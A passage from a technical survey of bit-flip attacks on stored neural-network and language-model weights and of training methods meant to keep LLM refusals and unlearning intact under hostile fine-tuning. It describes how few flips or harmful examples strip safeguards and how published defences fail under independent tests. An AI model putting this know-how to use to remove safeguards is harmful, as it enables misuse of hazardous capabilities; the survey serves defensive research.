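Supporters of flatness can still defend the second claim for similar adversarially trained models if they measure robust loss with new attacks at each weight setting. The scaled networks do not undermine this claim, because multiplying w by 100 makes the ordinary loss look flat but also makes successful attacks far more damaging, so an accurate measure of robust loss would rise. Supporters can also defend a local version of the third claim, since small input changes cannot raise the loss much if the features change slowly and the slope and curvature of the loss are both small.

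Sceptics can argue that a flat ordinary loss is not evidence of robustness, since confidence alone can produce it. They can also point out that methods that flatten the robust loss usually change how well the network fits its training data. Testing the fourth claim properly would require models that differ in robust-loss sharpness but have the same confidence and robust accuracy on training images. None of these experiments controlled for both.

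## Bit-flip attacks on stored weights and training to resist them

SAM's adversary changes weights only during training, but hardware faults can change the weights of a model in use by flipping stored bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that a corrupted weight affects every later output. Research on how well networks tolerate weight changes is older than research on adversarial images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace it back at least to a 1993 paper by Murray and Edwards.

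### How one bit changes a weight

An 8-bit format stores each weight as an integer between −128 and 127, which the software multiplies by a step size shared by the whole layer. In two's complement, the usual encoding, the eight bits have place values of −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.127, the step size is 0.001, and a weight of 0.005 becomes the integer 5, or 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, so the weight falls to 0.004. Flipping the first bit gives −123, so the weight becomes −0.123, which has the wrong sign and is almost as large in magnitude as the layer's largest weight.

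A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set a power of two, and ten fraction bits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of 0.5, whose exponent bits are 01110. Flipping the first exponent bit multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, giving 32,768, while flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.5005.

Quantizing weights to 8-bit integers limits the damage from a single bit flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight was enough to make a ResNet-18 fail on ImageNet. In an 8-bit version of the network, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

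### Faults in graphics-card memory

Memory chips hold each bit as electric charge in a cell. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there. This Rowhammer effect can let a program corrupt data it has no permission to change. Only some cells are vulnerable, and they flip in particular directions, so an attacker cannot freely choose which bits to flip. *DeepHammer* (2020), an early attack on neural networks, accounted for these limits when choosing which weight bits to target.

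Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show the effect on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight flippable bits in the parts of memory they tested. They then used one flip at a time to corrupt 16-bit ImageNet classifiers. A flip in the top exponent bit gave these accuracies:

| Network | Before | After one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
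| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to lower accuracy by a relative average of over 99%. Flips in the fraction bits never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, though a stronger attack might produce some.

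### Chosen flips in image classifiers

An attacker who can choose the bits needs very few of them, even in a quantized network. Rakin and colleagues rank bits by the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit, much as FGSM uses the gradient with respect to each pixel. They attacked 8-bit ImageNet classifiers until accuracy fell below 0.2%, where random guessing gives 0.1%. The flip counts are medians of five runs:

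| Network | Accuracy before | Stored bits | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 489 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 94 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 204 million | 11 |

The attack reduces accuracy only to chance, whereas PGD can reduce it to zero. Rakin and colleagues attribute this difference to all images sharing the same corrupted weights.

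The position of the flips also matters. On CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer of a VGG16 reduced its accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. An early disturbance can grow as it passes through later layers. The number of bits per weight had no clear effect, as networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights usually failed after 20 flips or fewer.

*Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes an attack that flips bits chosen to make a network less robust to adversarial inputs while preserving its accuracy on clean ones. Checking clean accuracy would not reveal such an attack, just as it doesn't reveal catastrophic overfitting.

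### Single flips in language models

Large language models have billions of weights, so one might expect them to tolerate a few errors. Guo and colleagues looked for single flips that ruin a model while keeping the changed weight within its layer's normal range. They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Model | 16-bit, before → after | Flips | 8-bit, before → after | Flips |
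|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 0% | 1 | 69% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% → 0% | 1 | 63% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77% → 0% | 1 | 79% → 8% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 0% | 1 | 64% → 4% | 5 |

The 8-bit results come from attacks on the integer weights only. Quantized models also keep some weights in floating point, including those of the normalization layers. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips in the floating-point weights too, one flip brought Gemma down from 73% to 0%.

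Each result is the best of three runs of the attack, measured on 100 questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero probably means the model no longer produces valid answers, rather than that it chooses wrong ones.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that vulnerability to single-bit flips differs between models. They simulated flipping 64 candidate bits from each of five selection methods, one at a time, in 8-bit weights. On Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 bits chosen by the most damaging method each cut MMLU accuracy by at least half when flipped. On Gemma 2 2B, only three of the 320 candidates did so, all from the gradient-based method of Rakin and colleagues.

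For Llama 2 7B, the most damaging method had only one bit that halved accuracy. This understates the harm because the model started at 47.1% accuracy, so even a fall to chance would be a relative loss of just 47%. Of the 64 bits, 61 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from about 8 to over 1,000. All 64 also cut accuracy by at least half in three vision-language models built on Llama 2, although Wang and colleagues had not searched those models for vulnerable bits.

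Changing a single weight of ordinary size can do a lot of damage because the effect also depends on the weight's input. If the weight changes by v and its input is x, the layer's output changes by vx. A change of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the output if the input is 1, but it adds 100 if the input is 1,000. Language models have a few extremely large internal activations, and Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in these outliers partly explain why some models are more vulnerable than others.

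Random flips can occasionally hit such a weak point. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that flipped bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000. Most trials left perplexity near its normal range, but 26 pushed it above 100. In representative failures, a single flip could reproduce the collapse.

Bit flips can do more than reduce accuracy. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made language models keep generating text until they reached the maximum length on over 90% of prompts, which wastes computation. According to *TFL* (2026), an earlier attack called PrisonBreak needed fewer than 25 flips to bypass a model's safety mechanisms.

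### Flips outside SAM's ball

SAM protects against a small change spread over all the weights, while a bit-flip attack makes a few large changes. A SAM perturbation with ρ = 0.1, spread evenly over WideResNet-28-10's 36.5 million weights, moves each weight by about 0.00002, a sixtieth of the step size in the 8-bit example above. Flipping the top bit of one weight in that example moves it by 0.128, which is larger than ρ and therefore outside the ball of perturbations SAM considers.

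The weight changes in AWP are also too small. A layer of 100,000 weights with a typical size of 0.03 has a norm of about 9.5, so with γ = 0.005, AWP can move the whole layer by a distance of only 0.047.

Low curvature at the trained weights does not determine how much the loss rises at the distance of a bit-flip attack. Suppose the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a minimum is 1, about the value Foret and colleagues measured after training with SAM. Thirteen flips that each change one weight by 0.128 move the weight vector by 0.46. If the loss were quadratic, it could rise by at most ½ × 0.46², or 0.11. But a misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so an attack that ruins the classifier has to rely on the loss's shape outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, and SAM never trains the network there.

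The set of possible attacks is also discrete. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from ResNet-18's 94 million, and the loss after one set of flips may be a poor guide to the loss after another. In a small ball around the weights, the loss changes smoothly, so a single gradient can protect against many nearby perturbations.

Rounding errors are much closer than bit flips to the perturbations SAM trains against, because quantization moves each weight by at most half a step. *Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies SAM's objective to quantized networks. Good results on quantized networks would not imply resistance to an attacker who flips the top bits of the weights.

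### Binarized and clustered weights

Bit-flip attacks rely on turning small weights into large ones, so one defence is to give all weights the same magnitude. Binarization does this by storing each weight as a single bit, which represents +1 or −1 times a shared scale. Flipping the bit reverses the weight's sign but cannot change its magnitude.

He and colleagues proposed binarization as a defence in 2020, along with a milder method called piecewise clustering. Clustering adds a penalty during training that pulls the positive weights in each layer towards one common value and the negative weights towards another. As *ZeBRA* (2021) explains, this turns the usual bell-shaped distribution of weights into one with two peaks. If the peaks are at the integers 64 and −64, flipping the top bit of 64 still changes it by 128, but the result, −64, is an ordinary weight for that layer rather than an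 outlier.

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports that clustering lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%. *RA-BNN* (2021) describes binarization as the most effective existing defence and tries to make binary networks more accurate as well as robust.

Later attacks overcame both defences with more flips. *T-BFA* (2020), which makes a network assign images to a class the attacker chooses, succeeded more than 97% of the time. It needed about twice as many flips against clustered weights and five times as many against binary ones, but at most tens of flips. In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), changing the network's answer for one chosen CIFAR-10 image took an average of 18.9 flips with clustering, about 13 more than without it, and the attack always succeeded. Doubling the network's width also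 raised the number of flips needed, but by less than clustering did. *ZeBRA* needed fewer flips than the attack by Rakin and colleagues to ruin the accuracy of a clustered ResNet-20, and it used no real data.

These defences are more useful when bits are hard to flip. Raising the number of flips an attack needs from about 6 to 19 might have stopped an attacker with only the eight flippable bits that Lin and colleagues found in 2025. The same increase protects less on hardware with many thousands of flippable bits, although each flip must still hit the right bit.

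### Clipping and training with bit errors

Weight clipping can also limit the damage from a flip. If one outlier weight of 1.27 sets the range of an 8-bit layer, a top-bit flip changes a weight by 1.28. Clipping the weights at 0.127 reduces that change to 0.128. Clipping helps only if the network adapts by relying less on a few large weights. Dividing all the weights by ten would also make the flips ten times smaller, but not relative to the weights.

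*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), a study led by Stutz, combines weight clipping, careful quantization and training on bit errors. Clipping clearly improved robustness to max-norm noise in the weights. Rounding each weight to the nearest integer instead of cutting off the fraction also helped, especially with 4-bit weights. The study considers random bit errors because it aims to make chips energy-efficient as well as secure.

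For training against an attacker, the natural counterpart of the SAM objective replaces the ball with a limit on the number of flipped bits:

min over w of [ max over w̃ of L(w̃) ], where w̃ differs from w in at most ε stored bits

Stutz and colleagues also allow at most one flip per weight. Their search resembles PGD, but it projects onto a discrete set. The projection keeps changes in only a limited number of weights and resets the rest. In each weight that stays changed, it keeps only the most significant changed bit.

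In an earlier attempt at this kind of training, Rakin and colleagues trained a network on the sum of its ordinary loss and its loss after one chosen bit flip per batch, but the network did not become more robust. They attribute this to the huge number of bits an attacker can choose from, since some vulnerable bits always remain. That may be right, but the training was also much weaker than the attack, which uses a dozen flips or more. This result is therefore not strong evidence against training with more flips per batch.

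Training with random errors is simpler. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) flips between 1% and 20% of a binary network's weights at random during each forward pass. The update can either account for these flips or ignore them and use only the corrupted output. An update that accounts for a flip must reverse the sign of that weight's gradient, because the flip multiplies the weight by −1, so raising the original weight lowers the flipped one. SAM adds its perturbation to the weights instead, so it can apply the gradient from the perturbed weights directly to the original ones.

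Tests with random bit errors are weak evidence of how a model will handle flips chosen by an attacker. Stutz and colleagues prove a statistical bound on how far the measured error under random bit errors is likely to be from its expected value. But sampling random errors in this way cannot rule out a rare, harmful combination, such as the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18.

### Certified bounds for weight changes

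A certificate proves that no weight change within a stated set can alter a prediction, so it does not depend on finding the worst attack. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive such bounds for feed-forward networks when each weight may change by up to ε. For the last layer, the margin between two classes can change by at most

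2ε‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm of the layer's input z. The factor of 2 arises because the weights for both classes can move. For a change in an earlier layer, the bound also multiplies by a norm of every later layer, so it can become very loose in a deep network.

This set is a poor model of bit flips. Suppose z has 512 entries, all equal to 1, and the margin is 5. The certificate then holds for ε up to 5/1,024, or about 0.005, which is far less than the 0.128 change from a top-bit flip. But one such flip in the last layer changes the margin by 0.128, and 13 change it by at most 1.7, so the prediction is safe. A certificate based on the number of flips would cover this case. It is harder to find a tight one for the early layers, where flips can do the most damage.

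Tsai and colleagues also add their bound to the training loss, which avoids SAM's inner search. The robustness gains they report are for weight perturbations within their max-norm limits, not for bit flips. An earlier certification method can also guide training, but it needs extra optimization to compute its bounds.

### Error correction and checksums

Other defences protect the stored bits without changing how the model is trained. Error-correcting memory keeps extra bits with each block of data, which let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. It would have stopped the 2025 attack by Lin and colleagues, but they found that on the A6000 it uses about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

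Error correction is no longer a sufficient defense. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards without error correction. With error correction on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one forced a reset. They also used such errors to take over the system. An attacker with that much control could rewrite the weights directly, and no training method would prevent it.

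A checksum is a short code computed from the stored weights. Software can recompute it and compare it with the original. Because it depends on the exact bits, a suitable checksum detects even the flips of Guo and colleagues, which a test for abnormally large weights would miss. Checking takes time because the weights must be reread, and repair requires a clean copy of them. Errors that occur between two checks can still affect the outputs.

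### Sharpness-aware training on faulty hardware

Direct tests of SAM or AWP against bit flips chosen by an attacker are scarce. The closest work concerns noisy hardware, where every weight may be slightly wrong. This type of error resembles SAM's perturbation much more than a bit-flip attack does. *SAMSON* (2022) studies how the sharpness of the loss affects a network's tolerance of such noise. Its motivation is that earlier methods, which inject noise or faults during training, often lower accuracy.

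Some newer methods target sensitivity to errors more directly. *LEAN* (2026) modifies the training loss to change how sensitivity is distributed among the weights. It cites a 2025 paper on using the Hessian in training to make networks more resilient to corrupted parameters.

A useful experiment would train the same network with SGD, SAM and AWP, quantize the three versions identically, and count how many bit flips an attacker needs to ruin each one's accuracy. It should also record the largest weight in each layer, which sets the quantization step size. Otherwise, flatness could get credit for robustness that came from having fewer outlier weights. Clipping can also reduce outliers, without a weight adversary.

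## Training language models to withstand hostile fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a language model (trains it further, often on a small dataset) usually wants to remove its safeguards but keep it working, whereas attackers who flip bits usually want to break the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and some companies offer fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private. The safeguards at risk are refusals of harmful requests and unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

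Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, can make a model more likely to give harmful responses.

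Fine-tuning perturbs a model's weights. A defender wants weights at which the safeguard survives the worst perturbation an attacker can make. This is a min-max problem like SAM's, except that the weight adversary represents a real person.

### Unlearning with SAM

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply SAM to this problem directly. Unlearning uses two datasets: a forget set of text about whatever the model should lose, and a retain set of unrelated text. The usual objective is

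min over w of L_f(w) + λL_r(w)

The forget loss L_f is low when the model has forgotten the first set, L_r is the ordinary loss on the second, and λ balances the two. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set. If the attacker's goal is simply to raise L_f, the defender's objective becomes

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(w + v) ] + λL_r(w)

Each training step adds SAM's gradient for the forget loss to the ordinary gradient of the retain loss, which the adversary never touches.

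Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures expert knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their main unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. They combined it with SAM and with four other ways of smoothing the loss. The WMDP columns show accuracy on the biology questions, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%:

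| Training | MMLU | WMDP, before attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| With random weight noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| With weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

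SAM gave the best resistance to all three attacks but lowered the MMLU score by two points. It slowed relearning but did not prevent it, since 60 examples restored most of the lost accuracy. The gap between SAM and the gradient penalty after three passes is surprising, because the two objectives agree to first order. Higher-order terms, differences in tuning, or differences in how the software computes second derivatives could explain it.

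The benefit also depends on the unlearning method. After an attack with 20 examples, SAM lowered WMDP accuracy from 55% to 35% for GradDiff, but only from 61% to 58% for RMU. RMU updates just three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1–7 during RMU training gave more resistance than perturbing only the three that RMU updates.

On MUSE, a benchmark for erasing copyrighted text, the results were weaker. The original model scored 99.6 for reproducing passages from the Harry Potter books, and unlearning cut this to zero. Relearning raised it to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with SAM. For BBC news articles, the original score was 58.3, and relearning restored it to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with SAM, so most of the text came back either way. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score for the books after relearning to 53.0, but the score on knowledge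 the model was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models by placing adversarial text before each WMDP question. Plain NPO lost much of its effect, while the versions with SAM and with random noise lost none. This is direct evidence that tolerance to weight changes can carry over to hostile inputs. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the first few tokens of each answer, where the plain NPO model still made nearly the same predictions as the original model. A less encouraging explanation is that the SAM model can no longer give coherent answers on the topic. In one of their examples, it answers a biology question with a string of n's, with or without the adversarial text.

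### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

The radius ρ of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used is tiny for a model with 7 billion weights. On its first step, the optimizer Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate. At 0.00001, the highest rate they tried for NPO unlearning, the weight vector moves by 0.00001 × √(7 billion), or about 0.84. That is more than 80 times ρ, so the first step of a fine-tuning attack at this rate takes the weights outside the ball of radius ρ.

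A low worst-case loss inside the ball therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to the attacks in the table. The resistance that Fan and colleagues measured must come from changes in the loss surface that extend far beyond the ball. SAM may well produce such changes, but its objective doesn't require them, and a longer or differently aimed attack could still succeed.

### Simulating the attack during training

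One remedy is to replace the ball with actual fine-tuning runs. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that already has a safeguard and minimizes

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(w))) + λ₂L_retain(w)

Here attack(w) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is low if the safeguard survives. L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's hidden activations on that text. To protect against relearning hazardous knowledge, TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps and makes 750 updates of its own.

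Differentiating through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a lot of compute, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. SAM uses the same approximation, but Danskin's theorem cannot justify it in TAR, even for a perfect attack. The theorem requires the attacked weights to maximize the defender's loss, L_TR, whereas the simulated attacker minimizes a fine-tuning loss.

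The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then quickly fell again. Rewarding high entropy (predictions spread evenly over many tokens) eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions without a defence. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but accuracy averaged 64.9% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. However, TAR also caused a large drop in accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

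These averages also include some successful attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in training.

### Perturbing hidden activations

*Vaccine* (2024) puts the adversary between the input and the weights. While developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it perturbs the hidden activations h:

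min over w of [ max over ε of L(w; h + ε) ], with ε limited in size

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes the procedure as two passes. The first finds the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the activations in every layer. The second adds the resulting perturbations to the activations and computes the gradient that updates the weights. Each step therefore takes two forward and two backward passes, as in SAM. *Targeted Vaccine* itself perturbs only selected layers, which saves memory.

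The motivation for *Vaccine* is that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on its safety data. In an ordinary model, this drift began to accelerate about 1,000 steps into harmful fine-tuning, roughly when the loss on the safety data started to rise. *Vaccine* reduced the drift and kept the loss low. The approach fits the earlier analysis of a linear layer, which showed that, for any one example, a large enough perturbation of the layer's output can reproduce the effect of any change in its weights.

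A related method, Booster, simulates a harmful weight update and trains the model to be less affected by it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Booster's weight perturbation with *Vaccine*'s activation perturbation, on the grounds that the two perturbations protect different parts of the computation.

### Independent tests of the defences

Defences of this kind have often failed when other researchers tested them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings but shuffled the fine-tuning data, and found that changing the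 random seed could be enough to defeat the defence.

TAR also failed under some random seeds. Other small changes weakened the defences, including a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, slightly different settings, and a new prompt format at test time. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR is claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the revised paper by Tamirisa and colleagues claims hundreds.

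*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, had already reported some of this fragility. Attacks succeeded with higher learning rates and more passes through the data. At one learning rate, the defence survived three passes with one random seed and failed after a single pass with another.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals much more broadly. The study applied nine kinds of tampering, some without harmful intent, to 21 open-weight models and searched 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model, including five with added defences, exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack. The published TAR model was 0.12 below the undefended Llama 3 8B, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro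 before any attack, compared with 45% for Llama.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster and three other methods, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The method from *Targeted Vaccine* left harmfulness at 0.70 or above on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing.

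The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues retuned Booster for this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher for every version of Booster and TAR. These defences may therefore be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and can screen the data and limit the number of steps, but they offer little protection once the weights are public. *TamperBench* did not test unlearning, so SAM-based unlearning remains untested against a search of this kind.

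The best results against relearning come from a method with no adversary in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They write that attackers can consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps.

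Filtering probably resists fine-tuning better than unlearning because unlearning often leaves the knowledge recoverable through a small change in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, helped with this, but none of the combinations of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

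### Basins around a trained model

Chen and colleagues argue that local guarantees still matter, because much ordinary fine-tuning stays in a region where the model's abilities survive. They plot benchmark scores instead of the training loss. Along random directions in weight space, the scores of large models hardly change up to a certain distance and then collapse, so the plot looks like a basin. For Qwen2.5 7B, they show with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Noise of this size moves the weights a total distance of about 840, a thousand times the length of the Adam step above.

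The direction of a weight change matters far more than its distance. Along the worst direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance plotted. Fine-tuning fell between the worst direction and a random one. The path from Qwen2.5 7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random direction, while fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a narrower basin. Along the path of harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed quickly but mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived, which is what an attacker wants.

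Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction. Suppose a model scores p on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its weights carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the noisy model still scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wider basin allows a larger σ, and the protected distance grows in proportion.

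Like SAM's ball, the guarantee covers too small a region of weight space. With the paper's example values for Qwen2.5 7B, σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. One Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the weights about 200 times as far. The theorem also describes a model that receives fresh noise after fine-tuning. A company that hosts the model could add this noise, but an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to.

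The basin argument is more convincing for accidental damage. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier performance than models pretrained with Adam alone, SAM or a form of dropout. Random noise had barely helped image classifiers, but the noise here was much larger, with a total length of about 110, compared with the SAM radii of at most 0.5 that Foret and colleagues tried. A small GPT-2 model has no refusals to remove, so this experiment measures ordinary forgetting rather than resistance to an attacker.
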